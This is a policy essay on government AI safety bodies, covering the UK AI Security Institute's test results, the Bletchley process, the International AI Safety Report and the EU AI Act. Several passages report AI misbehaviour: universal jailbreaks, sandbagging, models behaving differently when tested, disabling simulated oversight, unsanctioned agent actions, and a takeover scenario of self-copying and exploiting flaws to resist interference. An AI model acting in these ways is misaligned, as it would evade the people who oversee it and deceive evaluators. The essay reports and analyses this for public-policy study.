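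Ten days later, Kyle (2025) replied in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance. He also kept loss of control within the institute's scope, writing that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

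The narrower remit fits premise 4 better than the original did, because that premise is strongest for weapons and serious hacking. But when Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that government should prepare early, they started from everyday harms such as bias. The remit also narrowed less than the announcement suggested, since the institute still studies political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

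The AI Security Institute's mission has also changed: it now aims "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and to develop and test ways of reducing them. This goal is easier to meet than minimising surprise, because officials can understand a risk well and still be surprised by when it causes harm.

The AI Security Institute reports on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion and can award more than £15 million in research grants.

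The institute's parent department is the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government and supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the transfer on 22 July, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Four months later, the institute's website still named the old department, but its page on the government's site lists the Cabinet Office.

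Moving closer to the prime minister could help with premise 6. Whittlestone and Clark worried that a measurement body might lack connections to the right parts of government, and the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, now also advises the new AI Taskforce at the centre of government on security. But Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, and an institute that competes with AI companies for staff would find it hard to replace them.

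### Two years of results

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published the first broad account of its findings, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It combined tests on more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. Testers normally gave each model ten attempts at every task and averaged its success rate. In some areas they also compared the models with human experts. The table gives some of the main results.

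| What the institute tested | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with people holding PhDs | 40% below the experts' score (2022) | 60% above it (2025) |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
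| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

The experts scored only 38 per cent on the difficult biology questions, so a model that scored 60 per cent higher than they did got about 61 per cent. The self-copying result covers 11 tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. Models did better on those early steps than on later ones, such as keeping a copy running, and the institute thought they were unlikely to complete the whole process in the real world.

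In a more practical experiment, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol, or step-by-step instructions, for recovering a virus. Those using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, that ratio would mean 54 per cent of the AI group had. This result matters more for policy than the quiz scores do, because it measures how much a model adds to what people could already do. Writing a feasible protocol is only one part of the work, but the institute found in separate studies that novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks.

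The results for safeguards were mixed. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours shows that a company can, with effort, make misuse much harder. But the institute's testers found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they examined. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public hacking competition, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

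These findings are good evidence for premise 1, since abilities rose quickly in several fields within two years, but they are weaker evidence about harm. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials said the findings came from controlled tests and were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk.

### The cyber trend

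In its published work, the institute has tracked hacking more closely than any other ability. It calculates time horizons as METR does, from a set of self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. It has timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes.

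In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) disclosed in May. At the earlier rate the horizon grows a little under threefold in a year, and at the later rate it grows almost sixfold.

Part of the change may come from the period each estimate covers. The published chart behind the 8-month figure went back to early 2023. The February estimate left out the slower years because it started in late 2024, when companies began releasing "reasoning" models that work through problems step by step. The February estimate was otherwise fairly robust: it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was removed, and METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2 months.

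Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed later that month, then broke both trends. The longest task in the institute's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth when the testers removed a limit on how much text it could process. With so few long tasks, nobody can tell from this set whether the models' true horizon was 12 hours or far longer, or whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

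The institute's simulated attacks are harder. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported a significant improvement on attacks of this kind. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May the institute gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

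Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to rank two models. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and one that succeeds in 6 could have a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, at 71.4 per cent against 68.6. Both models could finish the attack, which is what matters for security. In December the institute had written that frontier models "still struggle" with realistic challenges that require success at several stages.

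### Foresight, early detection or hindsight

The institute did not predict the jump, and didn't claim to have. It had said that the Trends Report should not be read as a forecast, and had described 8 months as an upper bound on the doubling time, meaning that progress might be faster. An official who read that carefully would have rightly expected rapid improvement in AI hacking, but planning around the published figure would have meant expecting it considerably later than it came. The institute's November estimate of the pace was too slow, and its next estimate was too slow for the models that arrived in April.

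It's also unclear whether a government needed its own institute to see the trend. METR had estimated almost the same doubling time for software. The institute added early access to particular models, as well as harder simulations for testing them.

Those additions did allow early detection in at least one case. The institute tested Mythos Preview before deployment, and Anthropic then restricted who could use it. Officials therefore knew about the model while few attackers could get it, but a comparable one soon went on sale. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the institute had just found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that, unlike Mythos, it was "generally available right now" (Willison (2026)). The institute may have briefed ministers on GPT-5.5 before its release, but everyone else learned the results when the model was already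 on the market.

Monitoring and blocking customers stops working once an equally capable model has public weights. On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute has found that leading open-weight models match closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. So officials who spot a dangerous hacking ability just before a model's release probably have about half a year before people can run something similar without supervision. That is enough time to warn companies and fix important software, but generally not to pass a law. A shorter gap would leave less time even for the warnings.

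The Trends Report described models that were already on sale, so the public mostly received measurements after the fact. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at its launch that the institute was helping the state understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". That may describe the institute's private work well, but it overstates what anyone outside government received.

Lead time is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the public evidence that anyone has is thin. The government credits the institute with helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems came into wide use. This is plausible, since its testers broke into every model they tried and companies have good reason to want the details. In the most specific account, the institute found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop a biological weapon, and the developer reportedly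 fixed them before launching the model. If so, the institute's findings changed a product before release, which supports premises 5 and 6.

Neither the Trends Report nor its accompanying announcement names a release that a company delayed or cancelled because of a finding. The evidence that findings led to government action is also weak. The institute passes them to the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security and published advice in 2026 on using AI to find vulnerabilities, but the centre might have issued that advice anyway. Confidentiality makes the institute's influence hard to judge from outside. A company that quietly fixes a problem has little reason to announce how bad it was, but outsiders also could not tell if the findings had changed nothing.

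### Abilities that the tests miss

The institute acknowledges that its test results can be too high or too low. They will often be too low because its testers usually use a model through the same kind of interface as a paying customer, and often can't train it further as a determined attacker with the weights might. They also don't always build specialised tools around a model. When they spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

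The limit on text matters even more. Testers cap each cyber task at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model processes, to keep results comparable over time. In the simulated attacks they allow up to 100 million, and they think performance would probably keep rising beyond that. The published time horizons therefore describe a model working under a tight limit that a foreign intelligence service would not have to accept.

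Testing a model once before release is also not enough if the developer keeps improving it under the same name. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both simulations was newer than the one the institute had tested before deployment.

Models might also hide what they can do, which researchers call "sandbagging". The institute has confirmed that some models can do this convincingly when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of models sandbagging unprompted and found none, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search could only catch models that wrote down their intentions.

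Other features make the tests too easy. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the attack started with the intruder already inside. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. That is a fair reason not to treat a simulation as a prediction, but it doesn't show that the abilities were harmless. Safeguards may have stopped most misuse, defenders were using the same models to find and fix weaknesses, and attacks can take time to organise or discover.

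The institute responds by publishing these limits, building harder tests and refusing to certify anything. It is now adding active defences to its simulations. This answers the charge of overconfidence fairly well, but it is less useful to a minister who has to make a decision, since the advice amounts to taking a positive result seriously and never relying on a negative one. Anyone reassured in December by the statement that models still struggled with multi-stage attacks would have had to reconsider by April.

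### The companies' influence

Critics can also ask who decides what the AI Security Institute tests. It needs the companies' cooperation to see a model early, so they largely choose which version it gets, when, and on what terms. It has formal partnerships with some of them, including one with Microsoft that it announced in May 2026. The founding paper envisaged seconding company employees to the institute, and several of the institute's leaders used to work at AI developers. None of that is improper, and such an institute would be hard to build without people who know the technology.

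The government's other interests are perhaps a bigger concern. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help grow the British economy, so the government was now a partner of a company whose products it was testing. Nobody has shown that this softened a finding, but an auditor with a similar partnership with a client would have to disclose it and might have to step aside.

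The Trends Report did not name the models or companies behind its results. The institute said it wanted to show general trends, not compare developers. But customers therefore couldn't tell which companies had weak safeguards, and those companies faced less pressure to improve them.

There is also decent evidence that the institute is not too close to the companies it tests. It writes its own questions and keeps the riskiest ones secret, so a company can't easily train a model to pass. It has published results unflattering to companies, starting with the finding that it could break every system's safeguards, and its 2026 reports named models. In August it disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. An institute too close to Anthropic would probably not have disclosed them.

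The harder problem is that testing the models a developer submits reveals little about those it keeps for its own use, where METR found the clearest signs that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts examine a developer's systems and practices as a whole and verify its safety claims, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The institute says that it already gets privileged access to companies' development approaches, but this access depends on the companies' cooperation. An auditor whom a company can turn away at any time is in a weak position to check whether the company is telling the truth.

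### Voluntary access and the dispute of autumn 2026

The founding paper acknowledged that the institute's research and evaluations would depend on access to frontier AI systems. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. Relying on such promises let the institute start work without waiting for Parliament to pass a law, and the arrangement seems to have worked reasonably well for almost three years.

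On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a Commons committee in a letter that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

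Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House reportedly wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Britain had made the same argument for lead time in 2023, but now the United States would get that time first.

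LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request explains what happened with Mythos 5.1, while other reports describe the two events without establishing a link. LBC also relayed a Telegraph report that the White House had changed its mind after Narayan lobbied it.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The Indian Express reports that Narayan was very confident about future testing, but said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

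Supporters of the voluntary approach can reasonably say that it survived. The institute kept its access to some important models throughout, and diplomacy apparently restored access to the rest within about three weeks, much faster than a court case or new legislation would have. Companies also benefit, because skilled attackers test their safeguards before criminals do.

The announcement left questions open, however, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the only model Narayan named belongs to Google. Opus 5.5 had been on sale for almost three weeks by then. If the institute received it only in October, it could still study the model and warn people about it, but it was too late to find problems before release.

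The reported obstacle in this episode was the American government, whereas the usual worry about voluntary access is that a company will refuse. Parliament could respond to a company's refusal by requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain. Such a law could keep an untested model off the British market, but it could not easily force an American company to hand over a model against Washington's wishes, and people elsewhere could still use that model to attack British networks.

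## The Bletchley summit, the International AI Safety Report and catastrophic risk

The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, in the same week that it made its own safety institute permanent. The summit's agreement named catastrophe as a possible result of frontier AI. If the case for public safety bodies depends on rare disasters that may never happen, people who doubt those disasters have little reason to support the bodies. Much of the case doesn't depend on such disasters, but that part supports a more modest kind of institution.

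### What governments agreed

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warned that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The harm might come from people misusing a model or from a model that does not follow human intentions. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI's capacity to amplify disinformation.

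The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration gave no probability or timescale for catastrophe and didn't define it. Californian legislators later had to define it by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage. The declaration's vagueness probably made agreement easier, because a government that put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten could sign the same sentence as one that put it at one in a million.

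To explain the urgency, the governments cited the "rapid and uncertain rate of change" in AI and capabilities that are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. Those are premises 1 and 2 of the argument for preparing early, and they hold whether the eventual harm is catastrophic or moderate. The Declaration also covers AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and calls problems such as bias and privacy "critically important".

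The governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to build shared scientific evidence about the risks and to develop their own policies in response, including safety tests and "relevant public sector capability". That phrase is the closest they came to promising public bodies. The agreement did not require any government to found an institute, and it set no budget, deadline or penalty.

Ministers also told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, would lead a "State of the Science" report. It became the International AI Safety Report, now the fullest account of what governments can and cannot claim to know about these risks.

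### The International AI Safety Report

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and over 100 experts contributed to it. Outside specialists review early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to senior scientists, civil society groups, AI companies and an advisory panel, and decide which comments to accept. The writers make no policy recommendations.

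The panel includes nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no representative. The British government commissioned the report, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes, and Britain's institute helps to run the secretariat. The writers control the content, so it would be unfair to call the report a British government document. But sponsors can influence a review's subject as well as its conclusions, and the subject has narrowed. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

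It discusses eight of them:

| Risk | What the evidence supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Many documented scams, blackmail attempts and sexual deepfakes | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Influence and manipulation | AI can change people's beliefs in experiments | How much it does so in ordinary life |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
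| Biological and chemical weapons | Models match or beat experts on many relevant tests | How much real danger this adds |
| Unreliable systems | Models sometimes invent facts, write faulty code and give bad advice | How often autonomous agents fail in real use |
| Loss of control | Early signs of relevant abilities, at levels too low to cause it | How likely it is, on which experts differ greatly |
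| Jobs | No effect on total employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for junior staff | Whether new jobs will replace the lost ones |
| Human autonomy | Early evidence that some users think less critically and trust AI too readily | Whether the effects last |

The International AI Safety Report puts no probabilities on these risks and warns that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe. Broadly, the best-documented harms are not catastrophic, and there is least evidence about the worst potential outcomes. To cause a loss of control, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do damage. In laboratory tests, some models have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to pursue a goal "at all costs". The report concludes that the systems studied could not yet cause a loss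 of control. Some experts think such a loss could end in human extinction, while others consider that implausible.

The report's findings rest on evidence published before December 2025. Two months after it appeared, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the British institute's trend for hacking ability, so the chapter on cyberattacks was soon out of date. An annual review can establish what scientists agree on, but it cannot give much advance warning.

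### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting too long for strong evidence. Bengio and colleagues explain that it arises because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to gather. The 2025 edition described the choice in much the same way and emphasized the risk that a sudden leap in capabilities could leave too little time to respond.

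The 2026 edition discusses the causes in more detail. One is a lack of scientific knowledge, which has become harder to address because models are better at recognising when they are being tested. The other is that companies keep much of the relevant information private, including what data they trained a model on and which safety problems they found during development. Competition between companies and slow legislation also make it harder to act on the evidence that does emerge.

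For example, some governments decide which models need extra scrutiny by how much computing power developers used to train them. Companies then found that they could improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it works out an answer. A model can therefore become more capable without crossing a threshold that officials chose when progress came mainly from training.

Governments can pay someone to find the evidence sooner, as well as choosing between the two options that "dilemma" suggests, acting or waiting. This is the best argument for a testing institute, though it applies only where the evidence exists. Testers can measure within months whether a model helps people to write a laboratory protocol, but no test can measure how often advanced AI leads to human extinction. Governments will have to make decisions about extinction risk without much evidence, however good their institutes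 are.

### Severity and speed

People often conflate two arguments for preparing early. The argument from severity is that government must prepare because the worst outcome would be extreme, even if it is unlikely. The argument from speed depends only on government repeatedly finding out about harms too late, so it applies even if those harms are moderate.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) state the severity version clearly in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The 25 researchers argue that companies are racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and that they could succeed within this decade or the next. Training signals capture developers' intentions imperfectly, so an autonomous system may pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it. If it were skilled enough, it might copy itself across many servers and exploit security flaws to stop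 people from interfering. Control could also pass to AI without a struggle, as companies and armies cut back on human checks for fear of falling behind their rivals. In the worst case, either route could lead to human extinction.

From this they conclude that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". This conclusion holds only if the danger is likely enough and preparation reduces it. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how such risks arise.

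The value of a public body that works to prevent disasters depends heavily on how likely those disasters are. Suppose the body costs £100 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a £10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is £10 billion a year, and the body saves £1 billion of it, or ten times its cost. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the body saves only £10 million, a tenth of its cost. Nobody has observed such a disaster, so ministers have no record from which to judge which figure is closer.

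Now suppose that AI brings four new but moderate harms a year, such as a new kind of fraud, and that each costs the public £10 million a month until the government responds. If the same body helps officials respond three months sooner, it saves £120 million (4 × 3 × £10 million) and pays for itself. If it helps them respond only one month sooner, it saves £40 million and isn't worth the money. So the argument from speed can fail too, but it depends on quantities that an auditor could estimate after a few years.

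Sexual deepfakes fit this version well. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in the 2026 report of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Automatic detectors tend to fall behind the software that produces the fakes. In one study, they performed about 50 per cent worse on deepfakes in circulation than on standard test sets. A body that tracked these changes would be useful even to someone who dismisses talk of extinction.

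But governments often act late for reasons other than ignorance. Campaigners and journalists can publicise a harm for years before ministers make time for a law, and in such cases better measurement would help very little. The speed version of the argument therefore depends heavily on premise 6, that government will use its lead time.

This version of the argument also justifies less. Moderate harms are a reason to monitor AI, collect incident reports and employ people who understand the technology, but they would rarely be a reason to halt a model's development. The 2024 paper recommends that governments be ready to license exceptionally capable systems, limit their autonomy and stop their development if dangerous abilities appear. Justifying these far stronger powers does require the severity version of the argument.

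To make such powers acceptable to people who disagree about the future, Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches a specified capability and relax if progress is slow. Sceptics who think AI will never reach that capability should expect the rules to restrict little. This is a good way to rely less on a disputed probability, but it means relying much more on tests of what AI can do. Because tests can miss a dangerous ability, Bengio and colleagues would also require developers to show that their plans keep risks acceptably low, so that a government need not prove that a model is dangerous.

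### Biological weapons as a test case

Biological misuse is easier to study by experiment than most other catastrophic risks from AI. Researchers cannot ethically or legally ask volunteers to make a weapon, but they can measure whether AI helps beginners with similar, harmless work. "Uplift" is their term for the improvement over a baseline such as ordinary internet access.

By 2025 models scored very well on written tests. The 2026 report describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released at least one model with extra safeguards against its use in making biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic said that they lacked definitive evidence of danger but could not rule it out. A company can reasonably be cautious on those grounds, but they fall far short of evidence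 that a novice could make a weapon.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The AI companies' safety filters were off, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

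The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show hand movements that text leaves out.

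This is consistent with the British institute's finding that AI greatly improved novices' odds of *writing* a feasible protocol, because carrying one out is a different skill. Models in the trial also made serious mistakes that a beginner would struggle to notice, such as often suggesting the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

AI may still have helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

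The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent with the internet and 40.4 per cent with AI. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 12 per cent with the internet and 27 per cent with AI. They overestimated both groups and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear, whereas most of the missed forecasts of benchmark scores were too low.

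Both sides can therefore cite the trial. Sceptics can say that the best direct experiment of its kind found no clear uplift, and that written tests had made AI look more dangerous than it was. Those who worry can reply that the data don't rule out a doubling, and that the average beginner is the wrong person to study because a catastrophe might need only one successful group. The sceptics have the stronger case on the models tested, at least for untrained people. The trial provides little evidence about how much AI helps someone who already has laboratory skills.

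The result is even weaker evidence about later models. For most of the study, participants used systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and they had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Later systems may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may get better at using them. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, which a real attacker would have to arrange, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

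The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, by which time companies had released newer models. If every careful experiment takes this long, the results will always be about the previous generation of models. A public body could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, a recruitment system and an approved protocol ready for each new model. That would be expensive, but ministers would learn more from these trials than from another written test on which models already outscore experts.

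### Tiny probabilities and present harms

One objection to the severity version is that it can justify almost anything. In the earlier illustration, a body costing £100 million broke even if the yearly chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000. If someone values the loss of humanity's whole future at a thousand times the original £10 trillion, the body breaks even at 1 in 10 million. Nobody can tell a risk of that size from one a hundred times smaller. The method can also support the opposite policy, because regulation presumably has some tiny chance of delaying a technology that would have saved everyone. Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over his wallet by promising an absurdly large reward.

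Supporters can reply that they aren't talking about tiny probabilities. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many experts expect rapid and transformative progress, and they described specific ways it could go wrong. Their case therefore differs from that of Pascal's mugger, who offers no mechanism. Other experts find the same mechanisms implausible, so the likelihood of disaster remains unsettled.

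A sounder reply is to require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures, so that banning a model would take far better evidence than testing it. Without some such rule, whoever imagines the largest disaster wins the argument. But the rule offers less protection than the severity version, because a disaster might come before the evidence does.

The other objection is that attention to catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. Officials, researchers and money are limited, and an expert who spends a year studying how AI might escape human control can't spend that year studying people who were refused jobs by a biased system. Bengio and colleagues answer that it is "not a question of either/or", because present and future risks often share causes and remedies.

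Some remedies, such as protection for whistleblowers or a duty to report incidents, would help with both discrimination and loss of control. An institute's daily work serves both purposes less often. Simulating an attack on a corporate network, for example, does not help a job applicant who faces discrimination. There are also signs that work on catastrophic risk is displacing work on other harms. The British institute gave up its work on bias, and the International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy after one edition.

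Still, a subject that one body drops can go to another. The report narrowed its scope partly to complement the United Nations' new scientific panel, whose 40 members published their first assessment in July 2026, according to *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026). The test of the crowding-out objection is where staff and budgets go. Specialisation has done no damage if the bodies that take over present harms have the money and legal authority to deal with them, but the critics are right if governments fund only the work on catastrophe, even if official documents describe both as important.

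### Institutes beyond Britain and the United States

After Bletchley, other governments set up or designated their own institutes. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a further declaration in Seoul (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

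In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change, with Britain as coordinator. The network's original mission statement had promised cooperation on safety research, testing and guidance. The new name describes a narrower technical job, which a government can support whatever it thinks about catastrophe. That may have helped to keep together a group whose members disagree about the dangers, and the American standards agency publicised the network's work under the new name.

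Without agreed methods, one institute may call a model safe and another call it dangerous merely because the second let it work for longer on each task. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first guidance on good practice when it met in Seoul in 2026. The guidance covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. France's institute added that evaluators with little time or money should first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change it, a step the British founding paper of 2023 left out.

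Governments outside the richest countries often give different reasons for wanting such work. India hosted the AI summit of February 2026 and has a nominee on the International AI Safety Report's panel, but it isn't one of the network's ten members. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 report that for India and the Global South AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". He supported tests for dangerous capabilities but also asked for fair access to data and computing power, and for responsible openness of AI models. On this view, being unable to use or adapt AI is itself a harm that governments should prevent.

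Proposals for an African AI safety institute have a similar emphasis, and their priorities include election deepfakes and tests in African languages. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the figure is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also report that models work less well in languages that are rare in their training data, and that users can sometimes get round safeguards by writing in those languages. An institute in Nairobi could find failures that testers in London or Washington would miss, which is a reason to set one up whether or not AI poses a catastrophic risk.

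Countries where hardly anyone uses AI are still exposed to disasters that start elsewhere, because a virus or malicious software can spread to them. They have good reason to want early warnings from the institutes that see new models first. Kenya belongs to the network of these institutes, but India and the other African countries do not. Even for members, the network's guidance is voluntary, and it does not require developers to submit models for testing or governments to share their findings with other members.

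## The EU AI Office: anticipation backed by legal powers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to look for dangers and reduce them before they cause harm. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can question and fine those developers and test their models. The developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later.

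### What counts as a systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines this as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the European market because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, for instance through products that other companies build on the model.

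The words "reasonably foreseeable" allow officials to act before anyone is hurt. They also give developers a defence, because a company could argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen a particular harm. The definition of high-impact capabilities is tied to the most advanced models, so it doesn't need amending as AI progresses, but a model that matched the best two years ago might now fall outside it and be just as dangerous as it was then.

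EU legislators explained their reasons in the Act's introductory paragraphs, called recitals. Recital 110 lists risks from weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, along with discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. The European case therefore combines the arguments from severity and from speed, and the law also covers bias, which Britain's institute stopped working on.

Legislators also needed a way to identify these models before anyone had measured what they could do. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens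 would therefore take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while using 17 trillion tokens would put it just above.

A company that crosses the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Otherwise it has four further duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55*:

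- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
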